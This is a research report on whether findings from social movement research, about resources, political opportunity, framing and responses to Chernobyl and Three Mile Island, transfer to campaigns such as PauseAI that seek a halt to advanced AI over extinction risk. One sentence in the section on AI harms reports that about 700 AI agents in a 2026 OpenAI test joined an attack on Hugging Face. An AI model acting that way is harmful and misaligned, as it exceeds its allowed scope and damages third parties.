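# Do the findings of social movement research apply to campaigns about technical and future risks?

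## What does movement research study, and how does AI risk differ?

A social movement is a sustained, organised public effort by people outside the ordinary channels of power to bring about or prevent a change. Examples include the early trade unions and the campaigns for women's suffrage and for civil rights in the United States. Sociologists and political scientists have built up a large body of findings about why movements start, grow and sometimes win, mostly by studying people who were protesting about something already happening to them, such as low pay or segregated schools.

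Since 2023, several groups have campaigned for a halt to the most advanced artificial intelligence. Their main reason is extinction risk, the possibility that such systems cause the death of all or nearly all people. Nobody has suffered that harm, and many people doubt that anybody will. This report asks whether the older findings transfer to these campaigns, meaning whether findings that researchers established in other cases also apply here.

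### What counts as a movement, and as success

Scholars define social movements in slightly different ways. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) define them as the people and organisations that try to transform society through the state by "mobilizing regular citizens for sustained political action". Such action includes lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches. The definition excludes business and professional bodies such as the American Medical Association, whose members already have political access. It also excludes public opinion, which the paper treats as a separate force that may affect policy on its own.

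Separating public opinion from participation and legal change helps, because people who say that a movement "worked" may mean that many people joined it, that the public changed its mind, or that the law changed. One of these often happens without the others. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay on behalf of the campaign group PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. In the online discussion under the essay, an Australian volunteer describes a first meeting with a politician's staff, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Surveys found that about four-fifths of people were concerned about it, yet hardly anyone had mobilised.

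Giugni (1998) complained in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that researchers had long concentrated on how movements emerge and mobilise and paid much less attention to their outcomes. When researchers did turn to policy, they first assumed that whatever helps a movement grow also helps it win. Amenta and colleagues found that a movement does seem to need high mobilisation before it gains political influence, but that the conditions that bring people out often hinder it once the issue has gained attention. They divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and carrying it out, and protest has the most effect on setting the agenda. A movement can also miss its stated goal and still leave its constituents much better off, or they can gain for reasons unrelated to the movement.

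Scholars disagree about how much movements matter overall. Some credit them with most of the important political changes, while others think they rarely have much influence compared with parties, officials and courts. Case studies of the largest movements dominate the literature, which probably makes the first view look stronger than it is. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) argues that the most important effects are often cultural, including shifts in public opinion. If that is right, counting the laws passed misses much of the influence movements have.

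### Four explanations of why people mobilise

The oldest explanation is grievance, a condition that people regard as wrong and want changed, whether or not it has harmed them personally. In *Social Movements*, a survey of the field from the late 1980s, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald describe relative deprivation, the version that was influential around 1970. In this version, people become active when they see their own group as worse off than another group they compare it with. Black Americans in the South plainly had such a grievance, but they had had it for generations, so it cannot by itself explain why mass protest came in the 1950s and not in the 1920s. A simple grievance explanation also fits poorly with evidence that the most deprived people seldom sustain more than a brief revolt and that movement activity tends to rise when a society gets richer.

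Resource theorists therefore treated discontent as more or less constant and studied what varies: money, staff, meeting places and existing organisations. The civil rights movement grew out of black churches, black colleges and local chapters of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Some resources come from what McCarthy and Zald called conscience constituents, supporters who give time or money but would not directly benefit from success. These supporters have provided all the staff and funding for some movements, such as animal rights. They also gave heavily to civil rights groups, although McAdam's work on the timing of donations suggests that the money mostly followed the movement's growth and so cannot have caused it.

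Political opportunity covers the features of the political setting that help or hinder a movement, such as divided elites or courts open to challenge. By the 1950s more black Americans were voting, their votes had shifted to the Democratic Party, and the United States was competing for influence among newly independent states. These changes gave civil rights leaders more leverage before they had organised any large marches. Lynchings had also fallen between 1930 and 1955. McAdam takes this as a rough sign that Southern whites had come to fear federal intervention, which made open protest less dangerous. Similarly, Jenkins and Perrow attribute the success of the American farm workers' movement in the 1960s to economic trends and political realignments that the organisers did nothing to bring about.

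The last of the four is framing. A frame is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done, and it resonates when it convinces and moves its intended audience. Low wages, for example, can be framed as bad luck or as theft. Civil rights leaders presented segregation as a breach of promises the American constitution had already made to every citizen, so white Northerners could support them without giving up any cherished belief. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article from the research group Social Change Lab, credits leaders such as Martin Luther King with joining scattered complaints into one story.

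Few scholars now treat these approaches as rivals. *The Wiley Blackwell Companion to Social Movements* (Snow, Soule and colleagues, 2019), a standard handbook, has separate chapters on political context, resources and framing. It also has a chapter on threat, which of the field's usual concepts is the closest to a future danger.

### Who is campaigning about AI

For years, people worried about extinction risk from AI tried to reduce it mainly by taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game" and traces the more recent turn towards protest.

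PauseAI is an international network that started in 2023 and is present in more than 15 countries. It asks for a pause in developing advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause a tool and say they would back a better one if it appeared.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. It demands a pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) until it is safe to proceed. It too wants a treaty, and its methods include petitions and grassroots lobbying.

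ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. By the definition above, it is a borderline case because it is half policy organisation, but it also helps tens of thousands of people write to their representatives.

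Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, citing the risks of both extinction and mass job loss. It practises non-violent civil resistance, which UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens to the approach of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

By the autumn of 2026, others were campaigning too. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October. The walkout's partners included a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers had asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government had declined.

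### What makes transfer doubtful

The most obvious difference is that the main harm, human extinction, has not happened. AI has already caused smaller harms. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. In 2026 around 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report that the campaign page *Do not accept* opens its case with. But the link between such events and extinction rests on argument, and most people rather like AI products. Social Change Lab wrote in 2025 that the risks "often feel too abstract or too distant" to move anyone. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much more about some other complaint against AI than about extinction.

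Movements have campaigned about technical and future risks before. West Germans and French people were protesting against nuclear power years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Climate campaigners spent decades warning of warming that few people had noticed, and opponents of genetically modified crops never had a disaster on Chernobyl's scale to point to. Extinction from AI differs in one way, because nobody would be left to protest about it. A reactor accident in one country can lead people in another to protest, but an AI accident could do the same only if it fell short of extinction.

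Ordinary people also depend on experts to tell them that the danger exists, whereas farm workers did not need anyone to explain low pay to them. Anadolu's Albanian-language report *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* quotes a man who joined hundreds of others marching through London in November 2026 to demand an AI pause. He said he knew it all sounded crazy, like science fiction, but that many experts were giving the warning. PauseAI US bases its appeal on surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from uncontrollable superintelligence at one in six, a figure that no layperson can check. AI shares this difference with the earlier cases more fully than any other. Nobody can see radiation, a gene or a global average temperature, and in each dispute the public had to choose which scientists to believe.

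The potential victims of human extinction from AI are harder to identify as a distinct group than the people affected in any of those cases. A planned reactor worries its neighbours. Climate change threatens people on low-lying islands, and some people's houses have already burned. Genetically modified crops concerned farmers who feared for their own fields and shoppers who could refuse to buy them. Extinction would kill everyone, so it doesn't single out any group. Many people who live near data centres are angry about them, but they are in no more danger of extinction than people a thousand miles away. The idea of a conscience constituent, someone who supports a movement without standing to benefit from its success, also fits badly here, because everyone who campaigns against human extinction stands to benefit from preventing it.

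Progress is also harder to measure in a campaign about AI risk. A union can count the pay rise it wins, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not occur, and a sceptic can always say it was never coming. The same is true of a nuclear meltdown, but opponents of nuclear power could at least count cancelled reactors, and climate campaigners can count tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI campaigners have no agreed measure of that sort. PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from making moderate safety measures easier to propose, which may well be true but is very hard to measure. Visible gains can also be reversed. Transformer notes that President Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

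The demands are technical, and they date quickly. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the year before. It counted a system as over the line if it met any one of three conditions:

- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic, in training;
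- capabilities that its developers could expect to exceed GPT-4's.

Four months later PauseAI (2025) had removed GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". By 2026 the original threshold would have covered products in everyday use. Climate policy is just as technical, but a temperature target can stand for decades, and protesters at a reactor site could make the same demand for twenty years. Da Rui and Fournes recognise the problem and argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies, which is why the placards read "pause" and the thresholds are left to the detailed proposals. Campaigners face the problem again when a legislator asks exactly what the law should forbid.

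Finally, the states and companies building advanced AI believe they are in a race. PauseAI conceded in 2024 that no country or company would hold back for long while others pressed on, and concluded that the pause has to be global. *Do not accept* records that in 2026 the company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development it could not make safe, saying that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing. Climate change has a milder form of this problem, because each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world. The problem was slight for nuclear power and gene technology. A government that gave up reactors lost a source of electricity, and one that kept out modified seed risked some trade, but neither had much reason to fear that a rival would gain decisive power over it.

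That belief may be weakening. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It is hard to think of a time when reactor builders or oil companies asked for a halt to their own business. Researchers who study political opportunity would see such calls as evidence of a divided elite, and would expect that division to help campaigners outside it.

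## When does a finding about one movement hold for another?

Anyone who expects a split among powerful people to help AI campaigners is assuming that what researchers saw in other movements will happen again. Campaigners reason the same way when they choose tactics. Transformer reports that some AI safety activists want to borrow tactics from the climate movement and others disagree. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out when this kind of reasoning is justified. Their examples are mostly medicines, school reforms and nutrition programmes, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the subject.

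### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

A programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Their children became better nourished, but the same programme in Bangladesh achieved almost nothing. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, trace the failure to who runs the household. The mother did in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh it was the mother-in-law, who had not attended the lessons and might pass the food to her sons.

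A study like the one in Tamil Nadu normally reports an average effect, which is how much better off people were, on average, with the programme than without it. The mechanism is the chain of steps that produced the difference, in which a mother learns what to feed a child and then does so. The supporting conditions are whatever else those steps depended on, such as the mother's control over the food. People who quote a study usually quote the average effect, which is the least likely of the three to be the same elsewhere.

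Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection with a chapter she wrote with Hardie, sets out the argument that anyone carrying a result to a new place has to make. It has three premises:

1. The policy contributed to the outcome there, for at least some people.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The supporting conditions it needs are present here, for at least some people.

Even an excellent trial establishes only premise 1. Establishing premise 2 takes a good deal of theory, and establishing premise 3 takes local knowledge. If either premise is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, however good the original study was.

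California's class-size reform shows how premise 3 can fail. Smaller classes had raised reading scores in Tennessee. California then cut class sizes quickly and on a large scale, so it had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other useful activities. Smaller classes may well have been able to help Californian children, but the state didn't have enough experienced teachers or space.

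Premise 2 did not hold in Bangladesh, because teaching mothers had no role to play where mothers didn't control the food. Hardie and Cartwright suggest describing the original success more generally. The principle "educate the person in charge of the food" might have worked in Bangladesh, where "educate the mother" did not. Findings about movements can be restated in the same way. Civil rights organisers relied on black churches, for example. Few AI campaigners could do that, but they could look for organisations where worried people already meet, which is a more general description of what the churches provided. However, the more general the description, the less guidance it gives on what to do.

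### A worked example of reweighting

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers test an appeal to join a campaign against a dangerous chemical. Among people who know someone the chemical has harmed, the appeal raises willingness to act by 6 percentage points. Among everyone else it raises it by 1 point. In the town where the researchers worked, half the population knew a victim, so the average effect was

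(0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 1) = 3.5 points.

Campaigners read about the 3.5 points and use the appeal in another town, where only 5 percent of people know a victim. There the average is

(0.05 × 6) + (0.95 × 1) = 1.25 points.

The appeal has lost almost two-thirds of its effect only because the mix of people has changed, since each kind of person responds as before.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general version. They ask when researchers may carry a causal effect from an experiment to a population that they can only observe, a property they call transportability. In their simplest case the answer is

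P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every group z.

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that somebody deliberately applies treatment x, and the star marks the new population. The formula multiplies the effect the experiment found in each group by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the results. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, knowing New York's age distribution is enough to adjust the results.

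The formula cannot produce a prediction if the original study included no comparable people. If everyone in the first town had known a victim, the researchers would have learned the figure of 6 for people who know a victim but not the figure of 1 for people who don't. Campaigns about extinction risk are an extreme case, because nobody knows a victim of human extinction. The prediction then depends entirely on how people without such a tie respond, and a study of people protesting about their own injuries may include hardly any such people.

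The formula also fails if the mechanism is different. Suppose the appeal seems absurd to people in the second town who know no victim, and lowers their willingness to act by 1 point. The average effect is then (0.05 × 6) − (0.95 × 1), or −0.65 points, so the campaigners would have done better not to make the appeal.

A less obvious failure occurs when the groups are a proxy for something else. Perhaps people who knew a victim responded strongly only because most of them belonged to the union at the chemical plant. In a town without a union, knowing a victim might then add nothing. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example in which language skill is a proxy for age. They also show that the simple formula fails when the treatment changes who is in which group. If an appeal gets neighbours talking, many of them may learn that they know a victim, so the share counted beforehand is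 the wrong one to use.

Researchers cannot always tell from data on the outcome and the groups which of these situations they are in. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the same data can fit two causal explanations that require different formulas, so researchers also have to know or assume how the effect comes about.

### Comparing mechanisms

Learning how an effect would come about in a new place can make the original study unnecessary. If campaigners knew every step by which an appeal would influence people in their own country, they would already know whether it worked there. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

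To judge whether a finding holds in another setting, Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) proposes that researchers learn the mechanism where they can study it properly, then compare the two settings only where they are most likely to differ (Russo, *Comparative process tracing*, 2009, a review of the book). His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould that causes cancer in laboratory animals. People who had consumed it also had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. As a shortcut, researchers look for a late stage in the process through which any effect of the poison has to pass (Khosrowi, *Extrapolation of causal effects*, 2019). If exposure makes a difference at that stage in humans as it does in animals, they can ignore any differences earlier in the process.

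Someone might come to join a protest by hearing a warning, believing it, blaming somebody, and deciding that turning up would help. Low-paid farm workers could skip being persuaded that the problem existed, so someone comparing them with AI campaigners would look closely at whether people believe the warning. If as many people in both movements decided that turning up would help, the difference in how they reached that decision would matter much less.

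Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much with prediction. The aflatoxin researchers could study people who had already consumed the poison and fallen ill, but someone planning a new policy usually has no such cases. His example is free bed nets to prevent malaria, which some recipients elsewhere have used for fishing. In a region where nobody has handed out nets, planners cannot learn from statistics how many people would fish with them. He suggests asking people, while admitting that they may misjudge or misreport what they would do. AI campaigners can likewise ask how people would react to a serious AI accident, and should treat the answers with the same caution. Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), praises Steel's account above all earlier ones but suggests that some inferences of this kind may succeed without tracing a mechanism.

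Findings can also stop holding when people act on them. Cartwright cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that a regularity in economic data may break down once a government tries to exploit it, because people adjust. Opponents of a movement adjust too. AI companies, like campaigners, can read about how seed companies lost the argument in Europe.

### Harrison's comparison cases

Most discussion of AI campaigns skips all this and relies on a historical parallel, so its conclusions depend heavily on which parallel it uses. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, and concludes that such technologies always spread. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, objects that a technology can spread eventually and still be delayed for a long time. For example, the Ottoman Empire had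 no printing press until 1727. He also thinks these are the wrong cases for judging whether AI can be restrained, because individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, whereas a handful of very rich companies are building advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China.

Harrison chooses his cases by two sets of criteria. The first concerns what drives the technology: who develops it, its intellectual, strategic and commercial value, the lobbying power of the firms involved, and what ordinary citizens would lose by giving it up. The second concerns why people want to restrain it: whether the perceived risks are present or future, whether they are catastrophic, whether a "warning shot" has shown the danger, and how much the public benefits. He also requires that protest might have made a difference, and he counts open letters and other public advocacy as protest.

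For six technologies, he estimated how much protests raised the probability of an outcome that occurred. An estimate of 10 to 30 means he judged that the protests made the outcome 10 to 30 percentage points more likely.

| Technology | Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth with reflective particles) | Cancellation of the SCoPEx experiment | 30–60 |
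| | Cancellation of the SPICE experiment | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| | Sweden abandons its programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| | President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| | Later international treaties | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Specific emissions reductions in British policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | German phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
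| CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | National bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified crops | De facto European moratorium, late 1990s | 30–50 |

These ranges are one person's guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests himself, and he discloses both. There is no way to measure how likely Sweden would have been to give up its nuclear weapons program without protesters, so the ranges are best read as a rough ranking.

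A more basic problem is that Harrison rates each technology as a whole for its similarity to AI, while Cartwright's argument implies that similarity depends on which lesson is being drawn. The geoengineering experiments were university projects, and Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large investments. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI company will back down, though they may still help predict whether newspapers will cover a danger that nobody has experienced. His criteria also leave out the political setting. Swedish activists were dealing with an elected government whose party was divided over the bomb, and a lesson from their success may hold only where both conditions are present.

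### Did those technologies have as much behind them?

Critics of such comparisons reply that none of these technologies had money or strategic value behind it comparable to AI's. The objection about money was fairly weak in 2023. Harrison notes that a 2010 German law extending the life of nuclear plants was worth around €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, yet the government reversed course the following year. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, his separate study of the campaign against those companies' crops, judged that their lobby had probably had more resources than the AI lobby did, "for now".

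That qualification has turned out to matter. Harrison compared oil companies with a combined value of about $1 trillion to OpenAI, then worth about $30 billion, and Anthropic, then worth about $5 billion. Both AI companies are now worth many times that, so campaigners can no longer take much comfort from his figures.

Nuclear weapons are the best test of the claim about strategic value. Sweden could build them by the late 1950s but formally renounced them in 1968. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal and had given it up by 1995. So states sometimes renounce a technology of great military importance. But both had other strong reasons. Swedish leaders thought a small arsenal would deter nobody and might draw the country into a war, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help to disarm. Harrison's estimates for protest in these two cases are among his lowest, which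 fits the objection fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union, which actually were racing each other, signed treaties to reduce their arsenals but kept nuclear weapons.

None of the six combines commercial and strategic value on the scale of AI. Nuclear weapons had no mass market, and nobody expected modified maize to be decisive in war. Fossil fuels probably come closest, but there Harrison credits protesters with bringing forward British climate targets, a much smaller change than stopping extraction. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use these cases to predict that protest can halt AI development, but a much weaker reason to reject their lessons about winning public attention or influencing the details of a policy.

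### What goes wrong when researchers study the winners

Harrison looked for cases where protest might have worked, and most writing about movements also leans towards large and successful ones. In another invented example, 20 of 100 campaigns won, and 16 of those 20 had held mass marches. Someone who studied only the winners would see that four in five had marched and would recommend marching. But 64 of the 80 losers, also four in five, had marched too, so a campaign had a one-in-five chance of winning whether it marched or not.

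Selection can also make a helpful factor look harmful. Suppose researchers write about a campaign only if it grew large or won. Every small campaign in their sample will then have won, while many of the large ones will have lost, so size will seem to reduce the chance of winning. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate it with two coins. If you know that at least one landed tails and you see heads on one, you can infer that the other landed tails, although neither coin affects the other.

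There is also an opposite bias. When opponents stop a technology early, people later tend to assume it was never viable. A short, successful protest is also easier to forget than one that lasted decades and failed.

Geddes (1990) and King, Keohane and Verba (1994) criticised comparative case studies for selection bias, though others disputed the criticism, as Seawright recounts in *Beyond Mill*. A careful history of a single victory can still show that something worked in one place, which is all Cartwright's premise 1 requires. To estimate a success rate, researchers also need to study failed campaigns, including those against technologies that spread anyway, such as the textile machines the Luddites smashed. Felix Kolb's study of the movement against nuclear power in 18 countries is more informative here, because the movement's success varied so much between countries.

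### Questions to put to a proposed lesson

- What exactly did the campaign change: the number of people taking part, public opinion, a law, or a company's behaviour?
- By what steps did it do so, and which step is most likely to be different for AI?
- What else had to be in place, such as a sympathetic party or a recent accident, and is it in place now?
- Did the original cases include people who had not been harmed themselves and knew nobody who had?
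- Did the researchers also look at campaigns that did the same thing and lost?
- If campaigners follow the lesson and it fails, what will have gone wrong? Hardie and Cartwright call this exercise a premortem, and recommend it because people avoid looking for evidence when they suspect they won't like the answer.

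## Do people mobilise against a danger they have not felt?

Most of the people who protested against nuclear power had suffered no injury from radiation and knew nobody who had. Researchers have also studied places where an accident or a risky project provoked no protest, which reduces the bias that comes from studying only cases where people mobilised. Their findings count against the idea that a movement needs direct experience of harm, since many people have protested about dangers they never felt. They also show that most people who lived through a frightening accident did not join a movement.

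### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the surrounding communities and reported in 1981 that anti-nuclear activity there had risen sharply. He called such an event a suddenly imposed grievance. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) defines this as an unexpected threat to people's rights or circumstances.

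The finding was awkward for resource theorists, because discontent around Harrisburg had clearly jumped and protest had jumped too. But Walsh didn't think the accident alone explained the protest. He gave some weight to the activists already there, and *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) cites him for the view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available".

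Walsh and Warland (1983) found in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* that only 5 percent of residents had no opinion on whether the plant should restart, but 87 percent of those who opposed the restart belonged to no organised group working against it. Those who joined were more liberal than their neighbours, followed politics more closely, and were more likely to have disliked nuclear power before the accident. The most common reason for not joining, given by about a quarter of non-joiners, was that they didn't know of any active group.

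Meanwhile, people protested in cities that the accident had not touched. The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Nuclear Fallout* describes a rally of 2,500 people on Boston Common, planned only two days before, and a crowd of students chanting "We all live in Pennsylvania". The Dickinsonian reported that about 7,000 people turned out in San Francisco. The organisers, the Clamshell Alliance in Boston and the Abalone Alliance in San Francisco, already existed and already had a local reactor to oppose. In May demonstrators held Washington's largest protest since the Vietnam War. *The Three-Mile Island Syndrome* (1979), a public television programme, attributed their protest to fear that the accident was a preview of what might happen later.

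### Chernobyl in four countries

When an accident affects only one country, researchers can't tell whether exposure or something else led people to protest. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 allowed a better test, because the fallout reached many countries at about the same time. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, reasoned that if grievances explain protest, similarly affected countries should have reacted similarly. They compared West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

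For western Europeans, Chernobyl was in some ways like a future risk. They could not see or feel the radiation, and any illness it caused would come later and show up only in statistics. They knew about the danger because officials, scientists and journalists told them.

Koopmans and Duyvendak measured protest using reports from one national newspaper in each country between 1975 and 1989. Where estimates of a crowd's size differed, they took the highest, usually the organisers', reasoning that the exaggeration would be much the same everywhere. In Germany the number of protests rose sharply after the accident, with blockades, sabotage of electricity pylons and mass demonstrations. Switzerland had only slightly more protests than before, but a few of them were large. France also had slightly more, but attendance did not increase significantly. In the Netherlands nothing changed, and a few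 dozen people came to the few rallies held there.

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that the amount of radiation does not explain these differences in protest. The Germans and Swiss did receive more on average in the first year than the French and Dutch, so ranking the four countries by dose gives roughly the right order for protest. But Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could estimate doses reliably in the first weeks, and that doses varied more within countries than between them. Some parts of France measured up to 400 times the normal level. Their local comparisons are more persuasive. Crowds demonstrated at the Brokdorf reactor in northern Germany, where little fallout had landed, while there were no protests at the two Dutch plants. People in Saarbrücken, Germany, marched against a French plant at Cattenom, which nobody in France was challenging.

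Germany differed mainly in having a large campaign already under way. A movement had grown since 1985 against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the Chernobyl explosion. The accident gave the campaigners another reason to act, and they already had organisers, national attention and a building site to march on. They also had elite allies, meaning influential people who took their side. The Social Democrats had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, and after the accident they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Even the federal president, a Christian Democrat, expressed doubts. The federal and Bavarian governments were still determined to build the plant, so the campaign still had a target.

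The French movement had dwindled after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept building reactors despite their promises. No major party changed its position after Chernobyl. The Dutch movement had largely demobilised after failing to close the country's two working plants in 1981. It might have revived in 1986, when the choice of a site for two more was causing controversy, but an election was near and the government quickly postponed the decision. The Swiss government did the same that October with a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, and protest there stopped growing.

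Officials also influenced whether people thought there was a problem. On the German side of a Rhine bridge near Strasbourg, children had to keep off the grass and lettuces were left in the ground, while French authorities across the river declared very similar lettuces harmless. The German federal government was just as reassuring as the French one, but it could not silence state and local authorities, several of which closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables.

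### Did protest change opinion, or opinion change policy?

Koopmans and Duyvendak then looked at a longer period and more countries. In the table, opposition means the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile, so a positive number means opponents outnumbered supporters. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. The next columns compare the share of electricity each government planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share it got in 1988.

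| Country | Opposition, 1978 | Opposition, 1987 | Planned nuclear share (%) | Actual share, 1988 (%) | Part of plan realised (%) | Protest participants per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 68 | 70 | 103 | 9,000 |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44 | 37 | 84 | 24,000 |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47 | 34 | 72 | 26,000 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43 | 5 | 11 | 15,000 |
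| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50 | 66 | 132 | – |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43 | 19 | 44 | – |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23 | 0 | 0 | – |

Living among reactors did not turn people against them. Opposition fell only in France and Belgium, the two countries that came to depend most on nuclear power. Early opposition did not stop construction either. In 1978 opponents outnumbered supporters in France and Belgium and were outnumbered in Italy and Denmark, the opposite of what one would expect if governments had simply followed public opinion. Across the eight countries, the share of its nuclear plan that each country carried out has a correlation of only about +0.3 with opposition in 1978, but about −0.8 with opposition in 1987.

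Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion on nuclear power followed from the success of the movements against it. People came to accept reactors they saw no way of stopping, but took their government's decision to give up nuclear power as proof that something was wrong with it. On this view, political opportunity mattered far more than exposure because it determined where movements could win.

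Participation did not follow public opinion. French and Dutch opinion were at opposite ends of the range in 1987, yet both countries had fairly low turnouts. Turnouts were highest in Germany and Switzerland, where the movements had been moderately successful. A first victory persuades people that protest works, but campaigners tend to win the easiest fights first. The Dutch movement, for example, blocked new plants and then found little political support for closing existing ones.

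The evidence against exposure is stronger than the evidence for this causal account. Polls from two years can't show whether opinion or policy changed first, and the second poll came after Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987 and the state gave up its reactors afterwards, which looks more like opinion driving policy. A large party changing its position could also have changed both. The study measures a movement's success by how much of the nuclear plan was carried out, although it acknowledges that British cutbacks owed little to protesters. It covers eight countries, and only four for participation, so one or two unusual cases can make a large difference to the results.

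### Twenty communities facing a risky project

The nuclear studies still concern a movement that became large in several countries. McAdam and Boudet's *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) instead started with 20 American communities, each with a proposal for a large energy project such as a liquefied natural gas terminal. Federal law required a formal review of each project because of its environmental risks, and in every community the harm was still in the future.

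McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one of the communities studied produced a movement, and it was short-lived. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs.

Wright and Boudet (2012), in *To Act or Not to Act*, found that movements emerged in 10 of 20 such communities. McAdam's figure is probably lower because he counted only certain kinds of protest, and a town can fight a project through hearings and letters without holding one. If so, his figure is the better guide to how likely street protest is, and organised objection is more common.

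Communities were more likely to mobilise if they had fought a similar project before or had no industry of the same type, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*. Wright and Boudet think people in these communities were readier to see the project as a threat. Political opportunity and resources also helped, but only when combined with this readiness. If familiarity with AI has the same calming effect, campaigners will find it harder to alarm people who use chatbots every day.

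McAdam concludes that mobilisation depends on whether a group comes to perceive a threat, and that the threat's objective size predicts little. He points out that people in badly treated groups face daily threats to their safety and income, and that these rarely set off a movement. Even an injustice happening in front of people may not be enough to mobilise them. In an experiment by Gamson, Fireman and Rytina, 33 groups of paid volunteers gradually discovered that the people running their discussion were using them to help an oil company against a petrol station owner. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. McAdam attributes much of the difficulty to the volunteers being strangers with no existing sense of themselves as a group.

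### Anger, efficacy and identity

Psychologists have studied what predicts whether individuals take part in collective action. A 2008 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears confirmed that perceived injustice, efficacy (the belief that acting together can change things) and identification with a group are important predictors. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report that feelings such as indignation had more influence than merely judging that one had received less than one deserved.

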